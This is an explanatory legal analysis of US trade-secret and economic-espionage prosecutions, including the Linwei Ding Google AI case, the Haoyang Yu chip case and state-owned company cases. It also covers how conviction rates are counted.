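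The order also left all seven verdicts in place, even though 97 secrets, most of the list, were unproved, because a count can stand on a single secret. Chhabria had separately rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). He overturned only the espionage verdicts, in August.

### A disputed chip prototype

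Haoyang Yu's case depended much more directly on whether a design was still secret. Yu, an engineer at the Massachusetts chip company Analog Devices, began copying its design files to his personal computer in 2016, according to *United States v. Haoyang Yu* (Montecalvo, 2025). He named some after Pokémon characters and disguised another as a picture called "Kids8600.jpg". The following year he registered a company in his wife's name and began selling chips that its website advertised as substitutes for Analog's or improvements on them.

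Prosecutors charged Yu with twelve counts of possessing, or attempting to possess, stolen trade secrets. In 2022 a jury convicted him on one count, which concerned a prototype of an amplifier chip called the HMC1022A, and acquitted him on the other eleven.

On appeal, Yu argued that the indictment referred to the finished chip, while he had only an earlier prototype. The appeals court held that the indictment, read as a whole, plainly referred to the prototype. The Intercept (2022), in a critical account of the prosecution, pointed out that Analog had abandoned the prototypes.

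Prosecutors had charged Yu with possessing the secret on about 14 June 2019, the day agents searched his home. Analog had put the HMC1022A on sale four months earlier, so Yu also argued that a competitor could already have bought one and worked out the layout. If that had been easy, the layout would no longer have been a trade secret by then. Charging him with the original copying in 2016 would have avoided the problem, but prosecutors had dropped their theft counts before trial.

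The court upheld the conviction. Its account of chip design shows why Yu's argument was hard to win. A designer runs thousands of simulations and takes three to six months to prepare a layout for testing. A prototype then costs $35,000 to $50,000 to make, and the first one almost never works well enough to sell. The HMC1022A was meant to behave exactly like an older Analog chip, so its function was no secret, but a competitor still needed a layout that a particular factory could manufacture.

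The arguments about the prototype and the timing also weakened each other, because the more the prototype differed from the chip on sale, the less anyone could learn about it by taking that chip apart. Abandoning the prototype did not make it worthless, either. The US Department of Justice's *Lexington Man Convicted of Possessing Stolen Trade Secret* (2022) says Yu sold his own version before Analog released the official one.

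### Long lists of secrets

In the Ding, Yu and Comet cases, the first list of alleged secrets was much longer than the list the jury accepted.

| Case | Alleged secrets | Accepted by the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Ding (criminal) | 112 | 15, according to his lawyers |
| Yu (criminal) | 12 counts | 1 |
| Comet v. XP Power (civil) | 20 at first, 5 at trial | 4 as trade secrets, 3 of them misappropriated; the appeals court later ordered a new trial |

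The cases count secrets differently, so the proportions aren't comparable. Juries also don't explain their decisions, and some items may have failed for reasons other than secrecy. For example, the jury found that one of Comet's designs was a trade secret but that XP had not misappropriated it.

Judges can strike items from a list of alleged secrets before trial, as the judge in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* did with number 96 on Waymo's list of self-driving secrets. A long list makes a theft look more serious, but it gives the defence weak items to ridicule, such as Google's cartoon. Ding's lawyers blamed the prosecution's "overambitious scope" for the gaps in its evidence. Prosecutors might have won the same convictions with fifteen well-chosen documents, leaving less to argue about on appeal.

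### Charging attempt or conspiracy

Prosecutors can avoid proving that the information was a trade secret by charging an attempt or a conspiracy. An attempt requires a substantial step towards the theft, while a conspiracy requires an agreement to steal and at least one act by a member to carry it out.

The leading decision, *United States v. Hsu* (1998), came from an FBI sting in which an undercover agent posed as a broker who could obtain the process for making Taxol, a cancer drug. The appeals court ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove the documents contained an actual trade secret, because the defendants were charged with attempting and conspiring to steal one. The ruling also weakened the defendants' claim to see the full documents, which helps companies that worry about exposing secrets in court.

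The jury convicted Huawei of conspiracy, a charge that depends mainly on what people agreed to steal. That makes the argument by Huawei's lawyer that nobody can steal a secret that isn't a secret weaker than it sounds.

Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant believed the material was secret. An engineer who copies a document believing it is public has not attempted to steal a trade secret. The charges against Yu included attempt, but the jury acquitted him on eleven of the twelve counts.

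Ding's indictment used the word "attempted" in its theft counts but cited only the parts of the law on completed theft. It also did not charge conspiracy, which would have been difficult without evidence that someone else had agreed to the copying. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Google's secrets were actually trade secrets.

### Skill and memory

Engineers can take their experience to a new job. When Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act, its sponsors said prosecutors could not use it to charge people for applying general knowledge and skills gained at a company. Similarly, under the 2016 civil law, a judge can't restrict someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

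Memorising a secret doesn't make it general skill, because the federal definition covers information however someone stores it. But someone who memorised a secret is much harder to prosecute than someone who copied a file, because the copy has a date and investigators can compare it with the original. The indictment against Yu alleged that more than 2,000 files in his possession matched Analog's bit for bit. The charges against Ding, Xiaolang Zhang and Anthony Levandowski also concerned files.

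The speed of an engineer's work can help show whether it came from skill or copying. The engineers who left Comet had years of experience, but they delivered complete designs and a development plan to XP in nine days. Yu sent his first design to a manufacturer two days after receiving its design kit, a step that typically takes weeks or months. His speed is strong evidence of copying in general but weaker evidence for his conviction, because prosecutors linked only later chips to the HMC1022A.

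Ding had built nothing, so prosecutors relied on his own statements. He had told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers. According to MLex, his lawyers told the jury that he could not replicate the technology and did not intend to. This was harder to believe because he had sent a Zhisuan chat group a document in November 2023 stating that the company had experience with Google's platform and "just" needed to "replicate and upgrade it".

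### What is hard about machine learning

Machine-learning researchers publish many of their methods, but several companies may independently discover the same unpublished method. Each company can keep the method as a trade secret until competitors generally know it. But leading laboratories hide their methods from one another, so a prosecutor may struggle to show that rivals didn't already know a technique. The prosecutor has the burden of proof, so that uncertainty should favour the defendant.

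Combinations of public parts are also difficult to prove as trade secrets. A company might train a model entirely with published techniques but keep its choice of techniques and settings secret. Courts accept that such a combination can be a trade secret if the combination itself is neither known nor easy to work out. An expert then has to explain why a competent rival would not have chosen the same parts.

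Krsulich compared Google's information to one piece of a complex puzzle, which is worth little without the rest. The comparison is less persuasive because Ding took 1,255 documents.

Failed experiments can be valuable too, because a rival who learns of them can avoid repeating them. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for the federal definition, such results can qualify as trade secrets. Prosecutors would have a reasonable criminal case over a copied log of failed training runs, but a very poor one over a remark to new colleagues that some method doesn't work, since the remark leaves little evidence and is hard to distinguish from ordinary experience.

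### Weights, chip designs and training recipes

Model weights are probably the easiest of the three to prove secret, although they stop being secret if the company publishes them. Nobody could arrive at the same billions of numbers independently, so a matching copy must have come from the original. The cost of training would help show their value. A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, but this produces different weights. The defence would have a better chance arguing that the company took too few precautions, particularly if many employees could copy the files.

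Chip designs are harder to prove secret because a competitor can often buy the chip. Yu's case suggests that selling a chip doesn't necessarily reveal its layout, but prosecutors still need evidence of how difficult the layout would be to recover from the chip.

Training recipes are the hardest kind of know-how to prove a trade secret. A recipe may combine published methods, unpublished settings and lessons from failed runs, and an experienced engineer will remember much of it. Prosecutors would have a far stronger case if the engineer copied a document with exact settings than if the engineer left with only a general sense of what works.

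Recent civil rulings on AI give little guidance on where that line falls. xAI got its restraining order against Xuechen Li without having to prove its secrets to anything like the criminal standard. Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because its allegations about OpenAI's conduct were weak, and she did not rule that xAI's information was public. Her concern about making employers liable for asking candidates about past work does apply to recipes, however, because engineers can hardly describe that work without mentioning some of what their last employer learned.

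## Proving that a foreign government was meant to benefit

To convict someone of economic espionage under Section 1831, prosecutors must prove both that the defendant stole a trade secret and that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents. Prosecutors lost all seven espionage convictions against Linwei Ding on the second point, although his theft convictions stood.

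### What counts as a foreign government

Under the Economic Espionage Act, a "foreign instrumentality" can be a ministry, a university or an ordinary company, provided it is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government", according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The Act sets no percentage for "substantially". The senators who managed the bill wrote that the question was whether the foreign government directed the company's activities in practice.

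This definition is wider than the one courts use to decide whether a company shares a foreign state's immunity from lawsuits and prosecution. For immunity, the state itself must directly own most of the company's shares, so owning them through a parent company isn't enough. The Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer that prosecutors accused of espionage, claimed immunity and lost because China's government had no direct majority stake. A company that fails this ownership test can still be close enough to the state for people who supply it with stolen secrets to be guilty of espionage.

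A private company in China doesn't meet the definition merely because it is Chinese. The Next Web made the same point about Ding, whose known connections were to technology companies. Every profitable company in China pays taxes to the Chinese government. If those taxes were enough of a benefit, stealing trade secrets for almost any foreign company would be espionage, and prosecutors would have much less need for the separate offence of trade secret theft.

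Before his trial, Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts. He argued that "espionage" implied a foreign government that had sponsored or coordinated the theft, and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, as Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* (2025) reported. The government that benefits does not have to know about the theft, and the thief does not have to deliver anything. Chhabria noted that Congress had in mind reputational, strategic and tactical benefits as well as financial ones.

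Chhabria was more doubtful about the facts. Prosecutors alleged that Ding knew of China's AI policies and wanted to advance them, but he thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the state rather than himself. Helping "China as a country" would not be enough. The charges survived mainly because of a memo from Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, about selling its services to public universities and city governments.

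The memo is dated 14 December 2023, about eight months after the last upload in the theft counts. When a defendant asks for a dismissal before trial, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a crime. The gap between the dates became decisive only after the jury's verdict.

### The gap in Ding's case

A defendant must have the criminal intent when he commits the act. If Ding copied Google's files in April to help himself and decided in September to offer his services to the state, the later decision does not change why he copied them.

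Chhabria placed the theft proved at trial between May 2022 and April 2023. Everything in the U.S. Department of Justice indictment's passage on Ding's intent to benefit the Chinese state dates from November and December 2023. On 17 November he sent colleagues a presentation that cited a 2017 notice from China's State Council, the head of its executive branch, calling for more high-performance computing. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, which rewards people who bring research from abroad. He promised in it that his product would help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure. The marketing memo also dates from December.

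The earliest evidence of state links presented at trial dated from September 2023, five months after the last charged upload. After the verdict, the Department of Justice cited the talent application and two state-controlled bodies that it said Ding had meant to help. In March 2026 the department told Chhabria that the record "overwhelmingly" supported the jury's verdict, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026).

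Prosecutors used later evidence to try to show what Ding had intended earlier. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a jury could find Ding had planned "even as far back as May 2022" to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese government. At a hearing in May, Boome said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could think Ding already intended what he later did. Chhabria replied that this was "too great a leap", Courthouse News reported.

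Boome's argument has some force, because people rarely announce a plan on the day they form it, and a judge reviewing a guilty verdict must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. But Ding's plans changed during that period. In June 2022 he had a job offer from another start-up, Rongshu, and Zhisuan may not have existed until after the charged uploads. This makes it hard to infer that he had a plan for Zhisuan's government customers at the time of the uploads.

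Prosecutors also tried to close the gap by counting the December 2023 download, made when Ding was plainly interested in state customers, as part of the theft. At a second hearing in June, Molly Priedeman, another prosecutor, called the uploads and the download a "continuing course of conduct" with the same secrets and the same goal, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Treating them as one crime would place the autumn evidence within the period of the theft.

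Chhabria was not persuaded. "The crime is completed," he said of the uploads, and he asked how a download eight months later could be the same crime. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

A charge of possession might have worked better. The Act also punishes anyone who possesses a trade secret knowing it is stolen, and the indictment cited that part of the law. Copying a file takes a moment, but possession lasts as long as the person keeps it, so an intention formed in December would still have overlapped with the crime. Prosecutors would still have had to explain this clearly to the jury and present convincing evidence of what Ding wanted in December.

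### The August ruling

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

Judge Chhabria also wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. He found that by autumn 2023 Ding had only developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

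This is the more debatable part of the ruling. A city that buys a better computing system benefits from it even if the seller cares only about the money. In 2025 Chhabria himself had accepted that a plan to provide services to government bodies was enough to support the charge. The timing argument is stronger because it holds even if selling to the state counts as benefiting it.

Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Incompetence is no defence to espionage, since someone can intend to help a foreign government and plan it badly. But prosecutors were asking the jury to believe that Ding had planned a government partnership more than a year in advance, and the evidence suggested he was improvising. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of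 economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), also cites both timing and ineptitude as weaknesses in the proof of intent.

An engineer who stole files intending to help a foreign government could be guilty even if he had never spoken to an official. Some reports overstated what prosecutors had to prove against Ding. Law360 wrote that the evidence did not prove he had "intentionally colluded" with the Chinese government, and The Next Web wrote that prosecutors never proved he was working for China.

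The government can appeal an acquittal like this one because the jury had already convicted, so a successful appeal would restore the verdict without a second trial. It normally has 30 days to appeal, counted from the ruling or the defendant's notice of appeal, whichever is later. By early December 2026 no government appeal had become public, and the deadline had probably passed.

### Engineers whose links to the state came earlier

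Fei Ye and Ming Zhong became the first people convicted of economic espionage when they pleaded guilty in December 2006. Agents had arrested the two Silicon Valley engineers five years earlier at San Francisco airport, as they were about to fly to China with chip designs and other documents from companies including Sun Microsystems and Transmeta. They admitted planning to make microprocessors through their own company and share the profits with the city of Hangzhou and the province of Zhejiang. The company had also applied for money from the 863 Program, a Chinese state research fund.

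Ye and Zhong, like Ding, were founders hoping to get rich. But they had promised part of the profits to government bodies, and they had dealt with the state before they were arrested with the documents. Because they pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether this was enough to prove that they intended to benefit a foreign government.

Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric's power business, took turbine files while launching companies in China that worked on similar technology. He encrypted files, hid data inside other files and emailed material to himself and a partner in China. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage but acquitted him or failed to agree on several other counts, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024).

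Zheng argued on appeal that he had wanted to benefit himself, not the Chinese state. The appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2024. Zheng had sought funding and partnerships from Chinese government bodies and universities, and had presented his businesses as part of the state's industrial policy. The court also held, as Chhabria later did, that a foreign government need not have coordinated the theft. A person can intend both to make money and to help a government, so a selfish motive does not disprove an intent to help the government.

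The conspiracy charge, which Ding did not face, also made timing less of a problem. A conspiracy lasts as long as the agreement does, so prosecutors can use evidence from any point in that period to show what its members intended.

An application to a talent programme can be good evidence of intent if it comes early enough. Xiaorong You, a chemist, applied to one in 2017, the same year she copied formulas for coatings used inside drink cans. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Ding applied after his uploads, so his application was much weaker evidence of why he made them.

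Evidence from before the crime can also be persuasive. Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, had corresponded with Chinese aviation officials for years and received lists of technical questions from them. In 2009 a judge convicted him over documents he was still keeping at home in 2006. Someone who has long supplied officials with documents probably keeps new ones for the same reason. Contact that begins months after the documents were taken is weaker evidence, because the person may not have had the officials in mind at the time.

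### Cases against companies

When the defendant is a state-owned company, prosecutors can much more easily show which government would benefit. They have still struggled to convict such companies because they must prove what the company knew and did.

In the Micron case, the Chinese state-backed company Fujian Jinhua hired the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC in 2016 to develop DRAM, the main type of computer memory. One of the engineers UMC recruited from Micron allegedly took more than 900 files. Prosecutors announced espionage charges against both companies in November 2018, the day they launched the China Initiative.

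In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and agreed to cooperate against Fujian Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the espionage charges against UMC. But in February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Fujian Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's secrets. China's backing for the company, which was never in serious doubt, did not show that the company knew where UMC's technology came from.

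The case against Pangang lasted even longer and ended without a verdict. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had wanted a better way to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, since the early 1990s, and had enlisted Walter Liew, a California engineer, to get DuPont's process. Liew allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang companies between 1998 and 2011. In 2012 prosecutors added the Pangang Group and three subsidiaries to the case, the first time they had charged a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Act. A jury convicted Liew in 2014.

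Pangang's trial finally began on 7 July 2026 and was expected to last about a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. On 13 July the Justice Department asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss the charges "with prejudice", which means prosecutors cannot bring them again. She agreed the same day.

The department gave no reason for the dismissal. Sidley suggests that the conduct was very hard to prove because it was so old and much of it took place abroad. That is plausible, since witnesses forget and documents disappear, but prosecutors knew how old the evidence was before the trial began. The dismissal is little evidence either way on whether Pangang was a foreign instrumentality. During the company's years of argument over immunity, courts issued rulings that prosecutors can use against other state-owned companies.

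Prosecutors in Brooklyn avoided having to prove that Huawei meant to benefit the Chinese government by charging it with conspiracy to steal trade secrets under section 1832 and other crimes, but not economic espionage. The guilty verdict of November 2026, which Huawei plans to appeal, therefore doesn't establish that the company stole for the Chinese government, even though American officials have long called it a security threat. Huawei's other criminal case, in Seattle over T-Mobile's phone-testing robot, remains open.

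### Which evidence has been enough

The table leaves out Huawei because its Brooklyn case did not include the espionage charge.

| Case | Main evidence of a state link | Timing | Result on espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Zhong | Planned profit share with a city and a province; application for state funding | Before their arrest with the documents | Guilty pleas |
| Chung | Long contact with Chinese aviation officials | Before and during possession | Convicted; upheld |
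| Liew | Contracts with state-owned companies | Alongside the thefts | Convicted |
| You | Talent-programme application | Same year as the copying | Convicted; upheld |
| Zheng | Funding and partnerships sought from state bodies | Alongside the thefts | Convicted of conspiracy; upheld |
| Fujian Jinhua | The defendant was itself state-backed | Throughout | Acquitted; misappropriation not proved |
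| Pangang | The defendants were themselves state-owned | Throughout | Dismissed during trial |
| Ding | Policy citations, talent application, marketing memo | Months after the charged uploads | Convicted, then acquitted by the judge |

In the successful cases against individuals, the engineer was already dealing with a specific state body, such as a city or a state-owned customer, or seeking its money around the time of the crime. Prosecutors did not need to show that the government had directly ordered the crime. A defendant's references to national policy are much weaker evidence, because founders seeking investors in China have good reason to quote the government's plans, whatever they think of them. American start-ups also tell investors that their products fit government priorities.

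These are only eight cases, and most went before different judges and juries. Zheng's evidence was not overwhelmingly better in kind than Ding's. Both men ran start-ups, looked for state partners and said they were working for themselves. The dates are the clearest difference between them.

### Whether to charge espionage at all

The best reason to charge espionage is that it describes some thefts more accurately. An engineer who gives a chip design to a foreign ministry has done something different from one who takes it to a competitor, and Congress set a higher maximum sentence for the former. Espionage can also be easier to prove than theft if the thief wanted to serve a government and had no interest in money.

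But engineers who found companies almost always want money, so prosecutors gain little from that advantage in cases like Ding's. Adding the espionage counts gave them another state of mind to prove. It also brought Chinese industrial policy into a trial about copied documents, which may have made jurors more suspicious of why Ding copied them. At an April 2025 hearing, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the espionage case if it had involved another country, Law360's *USA v. Ding* reported.

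Prosecutors need approval from the Justice Department's National Security Division to bring the charge, which provides some protection against careless use. That approval did not prevent the problem in Ding's case. A senior official may be well placed to judge whether a theft threatens national security, but Ding's acquittal depended on what he was thinking in spring 2023.

The Sentencing Guidelines recommend a longer term for a thief who intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, even if the conviction is for theft alone. The judge can normally find that fact on weaker proof than a jury needs to convict. Since November 2024 the Guidelines have generally excluded conduct of which a defendant was acquitted in federal court, so prosecutors who charge espionage and lose may also weaken their argument for a longer sentence.

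For a founder like Ding, theft was probably the better charge. The maximum for a single theft count was already ten times the sentence he received. Prosecutors would have a better case for adding an espionage charge if they had a message the engineer sent to a state body during the months he was copying the files.

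## How often prosecutions end in conviction

Prosecutors convicted 69 per cent of the people and companies they charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2008, according to Searle. The lawyer Peter Toren found in *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Bloomberg Law, 2012) that almost 85 per cent of finished cases ended in a guilty plea. Both figures could be right, because Searle's is a share of everyone charged and Toren's is a share of finished cases.

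### What each count covers

Searle's 69 per cent is about 101 of 147 defendants. The other 46 were not all acquitted. Some may have fled or still been awaiting trial, and a few cases had almost no public record. If 28 defendants fell into those groups, the 101 convictions would be 85 per cent of the 119 defendants whose cases had ended.

Searle also counted defendants, while Toren mostly counted cases. If prosecutors charge four colleagues in one case, get guilty pleas from two and drop the charges against the other two, the conviction rate is 100% by case but 50% by defendant.

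Toren's percentages don't quite match his count of trials. Pleas and dismissals together make up about 95 per cent of his closed cases, which would leave only about six trials even if all 124 of his cases had closed, but he lists twelve. Some of the percentages may be shares of defendants rather than cases, so the 85 per cent figure is best read as "most".

A dismissal isn't always a defeat for the prosecution. About 6 per cent of Toren's closed cases ended in permanent dismissal, sometimes because the defendant had completed pretrial diversion, a programme in which prosecutors drop the case if the defendant meets certain conditions. Another 4 per cent ended in dismissals that allowed prosecutors to charge the defendant again.

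Searle thought 69 per cent looked low compared with a conviction rate of about 90 per cent for federal cases that go to trial. The source for that rate is a Justice Department report for 2011, which counted 93 per cent of criminal cases as "favorably resolved". That appears to be a share of all resolved cases, most of which never reach trial. Comparing the 93 per cent with Toren's figure instead removes most of the gap.

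Later counts are less useful for measuring outcomes. Perkins Coie's *Criminal Trade Secret Prosecutions Under Trump* (2018) counted about 96 cases up to January 2009, almost the same as Searle's count, then 69 under President Obama and about nine in President Trump's first year. The law firm did not count the outcomes. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects federal court data, reports six prosecutions and three convictions in *Theft of trade secrets* for the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

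The three convictions and six prosecutions don't imply a 50 per cent conviction rate, because they mostly involve different people. In January 2026, for example, a jury convicted Linwei Ding in a case from 2024. The numbers are also small. If TRAC counts defendants, as it usually does, the Ghandali sisters and Mohammadjavad Khosravi could account for half of the year's prosecutions. Sentencing Commission figures can't provide a conviction rate either, because the Commission counts only people who have been convicted.

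| Source | Period | Unit | Outcomes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | 1996 to 2008 | 147 defendants in 95 cases | 69% convicted on at least one count | Little information on some cases |
| Toren | 1996 to September 2012 | About 124 cases | Of closed cases: almost 85% pleas, about 10% dismissals; also 12 trials | Percentages don't fit the number of trials |
| Perkins Coie | 1996 to early 2018 | About 174 cases filed | None given | No outcomes |
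| TRAC | October 2025 to about August 2026 | Prosecutions under section 1832 | 6 prosecutions, 3 convictions | Leaves out economic espionage |

### The AI, chip and self-driving defendants

The main US cases over AI, chip and self-driving secrets have 16 defendants. This total leaves out Huawei, whose case mainly concerned telecoms equipment, and the individual engineers in the Micron case.

| Position in December 2026 | Defendants | Number |
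|---|---|---|
| Pleaded guilty | Xiaolang Zhang, Anthony Levandowski, Peter Kim, Guy Galanti, UMC | 5 |
| Guilty at trial | Linwei Ding (theft only; appeal pending) | 1 |
| Acquitted | Fujian Jinhua | 1 |
| Open | Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and, as far as is known, Jizhong Chen | 4 |
| Never appeared in a US court | Weibao Wang | 1 |
| Not counted in the rates | Liang Chen and three others (Applied Materials) | 4 |

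The last step counted for the Applied Materials defendants is a pre-trial order from July 2021, so the rates below cover the other twelve:

- Of all charged: 6 ÷ 12 = 50 per cent
- Of those who appeared in court: 6 ÷ 11 ≈ 55 per cent
- Of those whose cases have ended: 6 ÷ 7 ≈ 86 per cent

The third rate is the fairest measure of how prosecutors do once a case concludes. The first rate is closer to what a company can expect when prosecutors charge someone, because it includes suspects who stay abroad and never reach a verdict. The first rate will probably rise as the open cases finish.

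These percentages are imprecise. The seven finished cases are the ones that attracted the most attention, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42 per cent to nearly 100. If the cases against the four Applied Materials defendants have all ended, the third rate would be 91 per cent if all four were convicted and 55 per cent if none were. Adding Huawei's conviction makes little difference.

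The number of people convicted also doesn't show how much of each case the prosecution won. Xiaolang Zhang, Levandowski, Ding and Haoyang Yu, the Analog Devices engineer, all count as convicted. Yu faced 19 charges, according to a headline collected in *United States v. Yu* by APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists. The jury convicted him on one. Prosecutors brought 67 counts against the four men and won convictions on ten, or 15 per cent. They dropped more than half of the other 57 counts in Levandowski's plea bargain, which is different from losing them at trial.

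### Jizhong Chen's unfinished case

FBI agents arrested the Apple engineer Jizhong Chen in January 2019, and he pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2022) reported that he still had no trial date in August 2022. *AirDrop偷走機密 蘋果造車洩密案* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the three Apple cases dated 29 November 2026, described him as denying guilt and gave no outcome for his case.

No plea, trial or dismissal had become public by early December 2026, almost eight years after the arrest, so the case is probably still open. If it isn't, it was most likely dismissed without an announcement, because the Justice Department usually announces convictions but seldom announces that it has dropped a case. A dismissal would lower the third rate from 86 to 75 per cent.

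One possible reason for the delay is a classified file unrelated to Apple. Prosecutors said a search of Chen's home had turned up the file, which came from the Patriot missile programme and belonged to Raytheon, a former employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Says Accused Apple Secrets Thief Had Patriot Missile File* (2019). It was among papers and devices from several of his former employers, and prosecutors cited the discovery in arguing for keeping him under close supervision. Federal courts have special procedures for classified evidence, which can add months or years to a case, but whether they explain this delay is a guess.

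### Why defendants plead guilty to one count

Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. Liming Li, the former chief technologist at the American subsidiary of a Japanese maker of measuring equipment, made a similar plea deal. A grand jury indicted him in May 2023 on six counts of possessing trade secrets, and he pleaded guilty to one in February 2025.

Prosecutors give up little by dropping counts. A single theft count allows up to ten years in prison, far more than any defendant who pleaded guilty in these cases received. Judges can also consider related conduct outside the count of conviction when they calculate the recommended sentencing range. That range depends heavily on the financial loss, so the loss figure in a plea agreement can matter more than the number of charges.

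Liming Li's agreement put the loss at $206,582.29, according to *Sentencing Memorandum*, by his lawyers, Olmos and Wu (2025). That total combines the $17,675 his former employer spent investigating him and the $188,907.29 a Chinese manufacturer later paid him for his work. Neither amount is the value of the source code he kept. Agreeing on these sums spared both sides an argument between experts about what the code was worth, but his lawyers still disputed that his pay was a loss to anyone.

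A plea also means that prosecutors don't have to convince a jury that each document was secret, and the victim doesn't have to explain its technology in court. These advantages probably matter more in trade secret cases than in most others. Ding's trial shows the risk of going to trial, since prosecutors failed to prove most of the alleged secrets.

A defendant who pleads guilty gets a lower maximum sentence, usually some credit for accepting responsibility, and an end to the wait for a outcome. Olmos and Wu wrote that while Liming Li's case was pending, the government had seized much of his savings, his bank accounts had been closed and no employer would hire him. They were arguing for a light sentence, so they had a strong reason to stress his hardship. But after two years in these conditions, even an engineer with a reasonable defence might plead guilty.

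Xiaolang Zhang's case differed from Levandowski's in that prosecutors narrowed it before any plea. The two are often grouped together because Zhang admitted so much less than the FBI had described. But his indictment, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018), concerned only the circuit-board document. Fortune reported that he pleaded guilty to "the single" theft count, and the available reports don't suggest that prosecutors dropped any counts.

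Zhang changed his plea at a half-hour hearing. The judge ordered the plea agreement sealed, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022), so the facts Zhang admitted in it are not public.

In return, he appears to have helped the government investigate or prosecute someone else. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) record that the judge granted a government request under section 5K1.1 of the Sentencing Guidelines, which rewards defendants who give substantial help of this kind. The minutes don't identify the other person. Protecting such help is a common reason for sealing an agreement.

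The same minutes list items that Zhang had to forfeit, including confidential documents from the chip companies Marvell and TSMC. Because the only count against him concerned Apple, his conviction did not establish how he got those documents or whether he had any right to them.

High plea rates are weak evidence that the original accusations were accurate. They show that both sides usually found some charge they could accept.

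### What separates wins from losses at trial

Toren counted only twelve trials in sixteen years, and prosecutors won a conviction on at least one count in ten of them (83 per cent). Cases that go to trial are not typical, though. Prosecutors tend to charge people they expect to convict, as Searle points out, and defendants with little chance of winning tend to plead guilty, so the cases left for trial are more likely to be open to dispute.

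Logs and seized devices usually prove the copying, so it is seldom the main dispute. Intent is harder to prove. In 2008 a judge acquitted a Broadcom employee named Shiah, who said the company's files were part of his "toolkit", the material an engineer collects over a career. The judge accepted this and found that he had not meant to convert Broadcom's secrets. Shiah had not shown them to his new employer or used them directly.

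Liming Li also called his files a toolkit, and his lawyers say there is no evidence that he gave them to anyone. But he admitted opening the files several times after his employer fired him. A judge might have believed him too, but by pleading guilty he avoided the risk of a trial on six counts.

Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer, pursued a job with a Chinese company while on medical leave, then copied thousands of confidential documents on her first day back. Officers stopped her at a Chicago airport on her way to China after she gave misleading answers about how much cash she was carrying. The judge convicted her on three theft counts but acquitted her of economic espionage because prosecutors had not proved that she meant to benefit the Chinese government. Fourteen years later, Ding's case also ended in a conviction for theft and an acquittal for economic espionage.

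Evidence that a defendant lied or hid files helps prosecutors prove intent, but it can't make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the case. Yu disguised his files, yet the jury convicted him on only one charge.

Prosecutors also do better when they can connect the defendant directly to the copying. UMC employed the engineers accused of taking Micron's files and pleaded guilty, while Fujian Jinhua, which was less directly connected to the copying, won its trial. Huawei's conviction for conspiracy shows that prosecutors can still convict a company without such a direct connection if they prove that its people agreed to steal.

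Insiders who work with others tend to leave evidence of such an agreement. In June 2020 Judge Edward Davila found Hao Zhang, an engineer who had no part in the Apple case, guilty of economic espionage, theft and conspiracy. The Justice Department said he had plotted with Tianjin University to take secrets from two American companies, one of them his employer (KTVU, *Chinese national found guilty of trade espionage*, 2020).

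In the Applied Materials case, prosecutors accused Liang Chen and three other former employees of conspiring to steal technology for mass-producing the semiconductor wafers used in lighting and electronic devices. The four allegedly intended the technology for a competing company based in the United States and China, according to Perkins Coie.

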